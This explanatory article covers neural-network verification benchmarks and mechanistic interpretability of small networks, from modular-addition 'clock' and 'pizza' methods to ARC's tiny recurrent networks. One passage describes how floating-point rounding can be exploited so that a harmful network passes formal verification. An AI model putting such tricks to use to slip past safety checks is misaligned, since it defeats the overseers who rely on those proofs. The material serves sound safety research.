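| Network's task | Weights | Property | Proved | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Right kind of advice in a given region | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predicted power flows stay close to the grid's limits | 62 | 6 | 69 |
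| Database and video-streaming software | 33,000 to 37 million | Errors stay small, or a larger input gives a larger output | 194 | 0 | 194 |
| Recognising small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Small changes to the pixels don't change the answer | 139 | 39 | 200 |
| Recognising large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Same, for changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 18 |

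The largest of these networks has about 10,000 times as many weights as an ACAS Xu network, but the proofs about it cover only inputs very close to 18 photographs, while an ACAS Xu property covers a whole class of encounters. A tool that can verify a network near one input may be unable to verify the same network over a wide region of inputs.

Engineers can also train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but this tends to make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained to recognise small photographs even if every pixel changes by up to 8 steps out of 255. It correctly classified 57% of unaltered test images, and the best verifier could prove the answer both correct and robust for only 35%.

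### How close the proofs come to language models

SafeNLP is the closest to a language model of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe. It has two networks of about 4,000 weights that sort sentences into two classes. One is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning.

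The benchmark's designers generated variants of each sentence with typing errors, altered words or different phrasing. They then took the smallest box, meaning a range for each of the 30 numbers, that contained all the variants. The property requires the network to classify every point in the box correctly. It held for 418 of 1,080 boxes and was false for the other 662.

The 418 proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model that produced the embeddings, so a new paraphrase could have an embedding outside the box, where the proofs don't apply. The 662 failures may be less serious than they look, because the points the network gets wrong may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

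Two other networks in the competition are transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. They classify images and have fewer than 80,000 weights each. Their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might be able to handle them. The NeuralSAT team, which develops one of the competing tools, has begun work on verifying large GPT models.

### When the proof and the program disagree

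Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round their results. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this rounding can invalidate a proof. They developed an efficient way to find inputs that violate a robustness property that a verifier had declared true. They also constructed networks that made another verifier give wrong results.

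A property proved in real arithmetic can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input x and later subtracts it. In real arithmetic the output equals x, so a verifier can prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1. But the common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, which is rounded down to 16,777,216, so the program returns 0 for x = 1. Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone who wanted a harmful network to pass verification could insert them.

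The verifier, Reluplex, is also subject to rounding errors. Exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used ordinary floating-point numbers and regularly checked how much error had built up. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results without guaranteeing them, so their 130 proofs are, strictly speaking, only very strong evidence.

VNN-COMP's rules also have to allow for rounding. In 2026 the organisers ran every claimed counterexample through one fixed program. If the program's output missed the exact definition of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that had found the counterexample got full points, and tools that had declared the property true lost no points.

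Verifiers can also contain programming errors. Ladner and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 tools, including the winner, α,β-CROWN, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, although its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code.

A false claim that a property holds is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because the organisers can run a counterexample but have no proof to examine. They notice it only if another tool finds a counterexample or they knew the answer in advance. One entrant, SobolBox, tries many inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is testing rather than proof, but SobolBox still got full credit for 115 true ACAS Xu properties. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that an independent program can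 check.

### Choosing the property and repairing the network

The usefulness of a proof depends on the property chosen. Property 2 seemed reasonable when Katz and colleagues wrote it, but it was false for 35 of 36 networks. They later decided that the networks were behaving acceptably and the property was too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may advise another even if the intruder is far away.

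Property 3 has the opposite weakness. It covers aircraft that approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so if they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second. The networks never advise "clear of conflict" at that point, which is reassuring, but a useful warning would have to come much earlier, and the property does not cover an intruder 5,000 feet away.

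Proving such properties, however many, does not prove that the aircraft will not collide. Whether following the advice prevents collisions also depends on how the aircraft move and how quickly they respond. Katz and colleagues leave that question to future work.

When a property is false, the verifier supplies an input for which the network is wrong, but not a repair. An engineer could correct a faulty entry in the lookup table without changing the others, but the weights in a network also affect its advice in many other situations. According to Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson's *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019), developers instead collect more data or retrain the model. Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix the fault they found with property 8.

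Earlier proofs and test results no longer apply once a network is retrained. Repeating the proofs in 2017 would have taken days of computing. Today's tools could recheck ACAS Xu in a few hours at most, so it is practical to verify the networks after each round of training.

Property 1 shows how little a proof of this kind explains. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove it for 41 networks, an average of 37,000 per network, and none of them shows how a network calculates the score. (Understanding a network can make proofs about it much shorter, as researchers found with networks that do modular addition.)

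### Proof as a basis for AI safety

Some researchers want developers of powerful AI systems to provide guarantees of this sort. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that AI systems should meet safety standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, because they may soon be at least as critical to safety. It proposes that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The paper describes a family of approaches meant to provide such evidence, and argues that they could plausibly do so without making the systems uncompetitive.

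The argument about who should supply the evidence is convincing, and it would also apply to evidence that isn't mathematical. It is much less clear that proofs can show that a system is safe. One difficulty is that a proof about a network concerns numbers rather than what happens in the world. To prove that two aircraft never collide, someone has to write equations for their motion, the errors in their sensors and the delay before they turn.

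Some analyses cover the motion of the machine as well as its controller. Before Reluplex, other researchers had analysed a lookup-table version of the collision-avoidance system together with the motion of the aircraft, looking for situations in which a collision was impossible. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone controlled by a neural network, and the best tools settled all 80 of its cases, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the drone in that benchmark is itself a small network, trained to imitate the equations of a drone's flight. The proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate, which has to be measured. Any guarantee about a physical system, such as a bridge, depends on measurements like these. Such a guarantee can still be useful, because it reduces the question of whether the system is safe to whether a few stated assumptions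 are true.

Scale is another obstacle, since the networks in these proofs are tiny compared with a chatbot. Progress has been fast, and Vibecheck suggests that AI systems can help build better verifiers. A developer might also avoid verifying the large model by using small verified networks to filter its inputs, as safeNLP proposes. This is a sensible precaution, but the filter needs a specification of what to stop, and most of safeNLP's own properties turned out to be false.

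The lack of a formal specification is the most serious difficulty for general-purpose systems, and faster verifiers will not remove it. ACAS Xu has only five inputs, with physical units, and five possible answers, yet the first specification of its intended behaviour included a property that was too strict. For GPT-4o, the rule against flattery in OpenAI's Model Spec was written in English. Nobody has an inequality that separates a flattering reply from an honest one, so even an infinitely fast verifier could not have checked GPT-4o for flattery in April 2025.

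## Modular-addition networks reverse-engineered by experts

The proofs about ACAS Xu show what the networks do in certain regions, but not how they calculate their advice. For a few much simpler tasks, researchers have tried to read the whole algorithm from a network's weights. In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analysed a network that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing the sum by 113 and keeping the remainder. For example, 100 and 50 add up to 150, so the answer is 37.

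The task has an exact specification and only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so running the network on all of them is enough to check its answers. The researchers studied the weights to learn how the network gets those answers.

### How the network learned to add

The network is a one-layer transformer with roughly 225,000 weights. An embedding turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers. An attention step mixes the two lists, 512 ReLU units process the result, and the last layer gives each of the 113 possible answers a logit. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the possible input pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

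The network had memorised the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around pass 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking. Here it depended on weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and so favours solutions with small weights.

### Addition as rotation

The numbers from 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn subtracts 113. The numbers can also wind around the circle k times, where k is a whole number called the frequency. This puts the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113.

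For each frequency it uses, the network's embedding represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. The middle of the network combines them according to the standard formulas for the sum of two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

These formulas need products, and a weighted sum cannot multiply one input by another. Attention can do so approximately. It takes a weighted average of the embeddings of a and b, and the weights also depend on a and b, so the result contains products of the two. The ReLU units do the rest of the computation.

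The last layer then compares the angle of a + b with the angle of each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the network can store them as weights. It adds up the results for all its frequencies:

score of c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

For 100 + 50 and c = 37, a + b − c equals 113, so every term is the cosine of a whole number of turns, which is 1. For any wrong answer, every term is less than 1.

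### Why one frequency is not enough

With k = 1 alone, the correct answer, 37, scores 1, but its neighbours 36 and 38 score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Other frequencies also give some wrong answers nearly the top score, but the wrong answers are different. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of the 113 in a full turn.

Adding several frequencies solves this, because each gives high scores to different wrong answers. The network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what each contributes if all five have equal weight.

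| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| Off by 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are those off by 16, and they score barely half as much as the correct answer. The scores serve as logits, so for the correct answer to be 99 times as likely as the runner-up, its logit must be higher by ln(99), or about 4.6. A network with five frequencies can get that lead by multiplying its scores by about 2, whereas a network with one frequency would have to multiply them by about 3,000, which would take very large weights.

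### Evidence from the weights and from removing frequencies

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's weights and activity followed regular waves. They then used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and found that only 6 of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding. The later parts of the network used 5 of these.

The researchers then checked the individual steps. The weights from the ReLU units to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. Along those patterns, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the ReLU layer's output. A sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

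The strongest evidence comes from removing parts of the trained network, because the account predicts which removals should do harm. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except those five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. When the researchers deleted the ten patterns from the ReLU layer's output, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from guessing, ln(113) or 4.73.

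Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, passed the same test. Each used three or four frequencies, which varied from one network to the next. The account therefore describes how these networks add, but analysts still have to find the frequencies for each network separately. The account is also approximate, since a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in only 433 of the 512 ReLU units.

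Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could also see progress that the held-out test had missed. They removed the five frequencies from copies of the network saved during training. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, this increasingly damaged its answers on the training pairs, although the network's loss on held-out pairs hardly changed. The network was already building the general method while it still relied on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. But Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the improvement would come, and they say the analysis took a lot of manual work.

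### Clock and pizza

A slightly different network can add in a different way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, like Nanda's, and the other had constant attention, which gives both inputs a fixed weight and so cannot multiply them. Both kinds arranged the numbers in circles.

Zhong and colleagues call the method that Nanda found the clock. The network with constant attention used another method, which they call the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b, which lies inside the circle:

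midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second pair of brackets depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 are at 240° and 180°, and their midpoint is in the direction of 210°. The pair 1 and 1 has its midpoint at 30°, in the opposite direction. Doubling either angle gives 60°, the position of 2, which is the right answer for both pairs. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. This requires absolute values instead of products, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

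The weakness of the pizza method is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre. On the 12-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. The two methods therefore predict different scores:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1, while the pizza score falls as a and b move apart on the circle. The network with constant attention showed this fall, and the one with ordinary attention did not. The pizza network got 32.8% of its answers right when the researchers kept only one of its circles, and it failed completely at certain distances between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The clock network got 100% with three circles.

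With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the pizza network's logits, but the clock formula, which describes the wrong algorithm, still explained about 75%. An analyst who had tried only the clock formula could easily have taken the 75% as support for the clock algorithm. They could not have caught the mistake by looking at the circles in the embedding, since both algorithms use them.

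Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the clock and pizza methods when they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others did not use circles. These results don't contradict Nanda's account of his own network, but that account doesn't necessarily apply to another network trained on the same sums.

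Later work suggests that the two methods are more similar than their names imply. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that their embeddings have the same form and that they differ only after the attention step. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5 is 8. Similarly, each frequency in the table above narrows the answer down to several candidates, and only the correct answer scores well on every frequency. Whether two networks have the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how much detail the description includes. An engineer could not learn from the abstract description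 that a pizza network is weak on opposite numbers.

### Two explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Addition modulo 113 is a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to shuffle five cards, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine shuffles and gave different explanations of how it works.

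Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the account of modular addition. They used representations, a standard tool of algebra. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices for x and y gives the matrix for the combined shuffle, xy. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network stores ρ(x) and ρ(y) in its embeddings, multiplies them in its ReLU layer, and scores each possible answer z by

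score of z = trace of ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z)⁻¹

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If z is the correct answer, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

Their evidence resembled Nanda's. In the network they studied most closely, two of the seven representations of S₅ explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with an approximation based on those two cut the loss by 70%. The researchers could extract the matrix for the combined shuffle from the ReLU layer almost exactly. When they removed the more important of the two matrices, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

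Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every ReLU unit received only a few distinct values, which depended on simple facts such as where a shuffle sends one particular card. Mathematicians call a set of shuffles that share such a fact a coset.

For example, one unit tests whether the combined shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to place p, and the second moves the card in place q to place 1. The combined shuffle moves the card from 5 to 1 only if p = q. One of Stander's examples assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. The unit subtracts the value for p from the value for q, so the result is zero exactly when p = q. A positive output rules out a move from 5 to 1. The ReLU sets negative results to zero,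 so a second unit with the signs reversed detects those. Tests for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places together identify the combined shuffle without matrix multiplication.

The table compares the two accounts on the evidence that Stander and colleagues discuss.

| Observation | Multiplying matrices | Cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights concentrate on a few representations | Expected | Expected, because patterns based on cosets do this too |
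| Logits follow the trace | Expected | Expected, because the trace rises with the number of shared cosets |
| Units receive only a few distinct values | Not predicted | Expected |
| Replacing each ReLU with an absolute value improves the network | Not predicted | Expected, because one unit then does the work of two |

The absolute-value test was a good one because few people would have expected it to succeed if they didn't know the coset account. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the ReLU layer made no difference, as the account predicts, while reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero. Removing all the units that did not fit the coset pattern did not affect accuracy in 126 of the networks.

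Stander and colleagues found no sign that the ReLU layer multiplies matrices, except for the representation that records only whether a shuffle is odd or even, where each matrix is a single number. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the layer contains the matrix for the combined shuffle, but it could be there without multiplication, since the layer has to identify that shuffle somehow. Removing the matrix would harm performance whether or not the layer multiplies. Zech and colleagues faced the same problem when they found the hospital's identity in X-rays, since a network may not use all the information that is present.

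Both teams worked on a problem that mathematicians understand completely, and they could test every possible input. Even so, Stander and colleagues concluded that it was "incredibly difficult" to be confident about an interpretation.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to grade explanations that does not depend on how persuasive they are. Their method uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof whose bound is still close to the true accuracy.

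The proof cannot simply assume the explanation is correct. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof assumes the value that would do the most damage. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound too low but never too high. (General-purpose verifiers, such as those used on ACAS Xu, do not rely on an explanation at all.)

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have attention but no ReLU layer. They give larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy what they attend to. For the inputs 10, 40, 41 and 42, a typical network puts about 73% of its attention on 42, 21% on 41 and 6% on 40.

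There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, but the explanation reduces the work of checking them. Attention produces a weighted average, so if a network is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on mixtures of them. That leaves on the order of 64³, or about 260,000, cases to check. A shorter proof also uses the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. It groups all numbers well below the largest one and assumes the worst case for them. The table gives average results.

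| Proof | Proved accuracy | Approximate calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Treat all much smaller numbers together | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Same, without using the fact that some quantities hardly vary | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The proofs in the last two rows take about the same work, but the one that uses an extra piece of understanding gives a bound twice as high. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally used more of the explanation and gave looser bounds. For proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

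*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, whatever method produced it. If the proof is correct, someone who doesn't follow the explanation can still rely on the bound. However, Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle was the part of the network the explanation did not cover. A network's attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In their product, the pattern "pay more attention to larger numbers" was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so the remaining patterns were tiny by comparison.

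To shorten the proof further, the researchers tried to simplify each of the four matrices before multiplying them. Each simplification caused only a small error, but they could not explain how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case, in which the errors reinforced each other. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

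Suppose, for example, that a calculation adds 64 leftover errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.08. A proof that cannot rule out 64 errors of the same sign has to allow for a total of 0.64, eight times as much. If this happens in three successive steps, the allowance can be 8³, or 512, times too large.

Gross and colleagues suspect that such errors often just happen not to build up, with no short reason why. If so, a better explanation of the main algorithm will not help, and the problem will probably be worse in networks with many layers. They suggest that future work might avoid the problem by estimating the typical effect of the leftovers without proving a worst-case bound.

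### A proof-based test of the rival explanations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to revisit the dispute about shuffles and found structure that both earlier teams had missed. In the most common case, the representation's matrices act on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each shuffle rearranges these vectors the same way it rearranges the cards.

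Each ReLU unit corresponds to a pair of these vectors, s and t. With a fixed vector u that all the pairs share, the unit computes

ReLU(s · ρ(x)u − u · ρ(y)t)

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Because a shuffle only exchanges the five vectors, s · ρ(x)u can take only five values. These are the distinct values that Stander and colleagues saw. The numbers also come from the matrices of a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, but the unit never multiplies ρ(x) by ρ(y).

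The last layer combines all 25 pairs. After some relabelling of the vectors, the score becomes

score of z = −(sum over all pairs of [s · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)t] × ReLU(u · (s − t)))

For the correct answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the shuffle that leaves every card in place, so the term in square brackets is s · t. This is largest when s and t are the same vector, which is exactly when the ReLU term is zero. The largest amounts that could count against the correct answer therefore contribute nothing. For some representations, Wu and colleagues prove that the correct answer always gets the highest score.

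They then turned each explanation into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The program based on their own account ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S₅ networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier accounts alone. This is good evidence that both earlier accounts were incomplete, although a team more committed to one of them might have found a better proof. The guarantee was below 95% for the other 55% of networks, so the new account may also be incomplete. They call it a step towards a unified explanation.

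Wu and colleagues also describe how Yip and others filled a gap in the original account of modular addition by explaining how ReLU units can do the multiplication. Together, the units act like numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up many simple pieces. Yip's group used this to compute a bound on the network's error in time proportional to the network's size.

More recent papers ask why training produces these structures. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies networks without attention and explains the choice of frequencies by a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which frequencies favoured by the random starting weights come to dominate. This would explain why Nanda's five networks used different frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the question to every finite group and, as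 its title indicates, offers a proof that networks learn representations. That proof does not by itself settle the dispute between Chughtai and Stander, who agreed that the weights concentrate on representations but disagreed about what the ReLU units do with them.

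## Networks of 10 to 432 parameters that experts tried to explain

Modular addition and shuffles have a well-developed mathematical theory, so the analysts knew what to look for. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, published a collection of tiny networks trained on simpler tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights). According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32. They also worked extensively on one with 432 but did not manage to explain it.

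The collection came out during a debate over how much of a network researchers should try to explain. ARC thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones. Large language models can easily do the tasks these small networks do, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain the small networks.

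### Reading a list one number at a time

The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 1, 5, 2, the answer is the first position. They are recurrent networks, which read the numbers one at a time and use the same weights at every step. A network with d units keeps a list of d numbers, h, which starts at zero. For each input x, it computes

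new h = ReLU(W × old h + u × x)

and after the last input it computes one logit for each position:

logits = V × final h

W holds d × d weights, u holds d, and V holds d for each position. The networks have no biases, so a network for lists of length n has d² + d + nd parameters. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Units | List length | Parameters | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
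|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Five units decoded |

### Ten parameters, region by region

In a list of two, the second-largest number is just the smaller one. ARC worked out a perfect version of this network by hand, and it is the easiest way to see how the trained one works. If p and q are the two units, each step computes

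new p = ReLU(q − p + x)

new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

The logit for the first position is p − q, and the logit for the second is q − p. For the list 3, 5, the units are 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second. The logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. For any list x₁, x₂, the first logit is x₂ − x₁, which is positive exactly when x₁ is smaller.

After some harmless rescaling, the trained network's weights have the same signs as these but different sizes. Because ReLUs make a network a patchwork of linear functions, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at zero. In each wedge, the second logit minus the first equals

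D = a₁x₁ − a₂x₂

where a₁ and a₂ are positive and vary from wedge to wedge. The network is right if D is positive when x₁ is larger and negative when x₂ is larger.

D always has the right sign in four of the wedges. In one of them, both inputs are positive, x₂ is larger than x₁, and a₂ is larger than a₁, so D has to be negative. The other two wedges contain the diagonal where x₁ = x₂. The network would be perfect there only if a₁ and a₂ were equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

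The network therefore goes wrong only on inputs in the two thin slivers between the diagonal and the line where D is zero. A line whose slope differs from 1 by a small amount δ makes an angle of about δ/2 with the diagonal, so the two slivers together take up an angle of δ. Pairs of normally distributed numbers are equally likely to lie in every direction from zero, which gives

error rate = (1/2,048) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

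The calculated error rate is very close to the one ARC measured by running the network. The calculation takes a few operations, while a test would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

### Thirty-two parameters and approximate symmetries

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so checking them one by one soon becomes impractical. Symmetries can reduce the work. In the perfect two-unit network, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps p with q and reverses the logits, so someone who has checked every list that starts with a positive number doesn't need to check those that start with a negative one.

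The 32-parameter network also has symmetries, but they are only approximate, so using them saves work but loses some accuracy. ARC derived two estimates of how often the network is right, which rely on different symmetries and need different amounts of computing. Each was roughly as accurate as running the network on random lists with the same amount of computing. ARC is less sure that the explanation is complete than it is for the smaller network. But the analysis was good enough to design a network by hand that was 99.99% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the trained network.

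### Five units out of sixteen

For the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for units that depend on only a few others. It found five, which it numbers 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7. After rescaling, they approximately follow these rules, where each right-hand side uses the values from the previous step:

unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

unit 6 = ReLU(unit 2 − x)

unit 7 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x)

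unit 1 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x)

The table follows them through the first four numbers of a list.

| Number just read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Units 2 and 4 always add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if every number has been negative. Unit 7 is the gap between that maximum and the latest number, so in the last row it is 5 − 2 = 3. Unit 6 measures the same gap but leaves out the number just before the latest one. Without the 5, the maximum is 3 and the gap is 3 − 2 = 1. Unit 1 instead leaves out the number before that, which is 1 in the last row, so the maximum is still 5 and the gap is still 3.

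These leave-one-out maxima are useful because omitting a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the new maximum is the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten maxima and gets 99% of lists right.

The hand-built network has 22 units, however, while the trained one has 16. Most of the 11 remaining units depend on many others at once, and ARC could not match most of the trained units with units in its own design. The trained network may do the task in a different way from the hand-built one, just as the pizza networks added without using the clock method. The rules above are also approximate, with larger errors in units that depend on other decoded units, and ARC did not work out how much these errors matter.

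### An explanation as an estimate

ARC views an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights. (Strictly, the prediction is of the loss that training reduced, but the two are closely related.) Estimates can be very crude. Someone who knew only that the largest network chooses among ten positions might predict an accuracy of 10%, which is 85 percentage points too low. The five decoded units should help improve on this, but nobody has worked out how to turn them into an adequate estimate.

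ARC used to call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Like the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues, it starts from the weights, but it gives a best guess instead of a guaranteed minimum. It can therefore treat small leftover errors as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise, but its guess can be too high, unlike the minimum from a valid proof.

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between deducing an average and inferring it from examples. Suppose a simple analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the output is 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A tester would conclude the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would use 1 for those hundred inputs and keep 0 for all the others, until something in the weights explained why they should be 1 too. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but a method that avoids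 random sampling usually qualifies.

The same post gives an example of how such an estimate could help. Suppose an AI system causes a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the system shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ per input. Measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million runs, compared with about 10¹⁸ runs to observe a catastrophe.

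### Measuring an estimate against random tests

ARC judges an estimate by how large its error is for a given amount of computing, and compares it with random sampling. For the 432-parameter network, the typical error of an accuracy measured on N random lists is

√(0.953 × 0.047 / N)

With 10,000 lists this is 0.21 percentage points. Each list takes roughly 2,900 multiplications, with 272 at each of ten steps and 160 for the logits.

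| Random lists | Multiplications | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290,000 | 2.1 points |
| 10,000 | 29 million | 0.21 points |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 billion | 0.021 points |

An analysis of the weights that used 29 million multiplications would have to predict the accuracy to within about 0.2 points to match sampling. A single prediction could be that close by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough random noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, repeating this many times, and averaging the squared error over the noisy copies. ARC has set this as an open challenge and says that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

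Behind the challenge is a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every type of network there is a mechanistic method that does at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. With about as much computing as N runs, the method should achieve

squared error ≤ variance of the output / N

The explanation can't be much larger than the network. The conjecture as first stated had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the same network and averaging the squared error over them.

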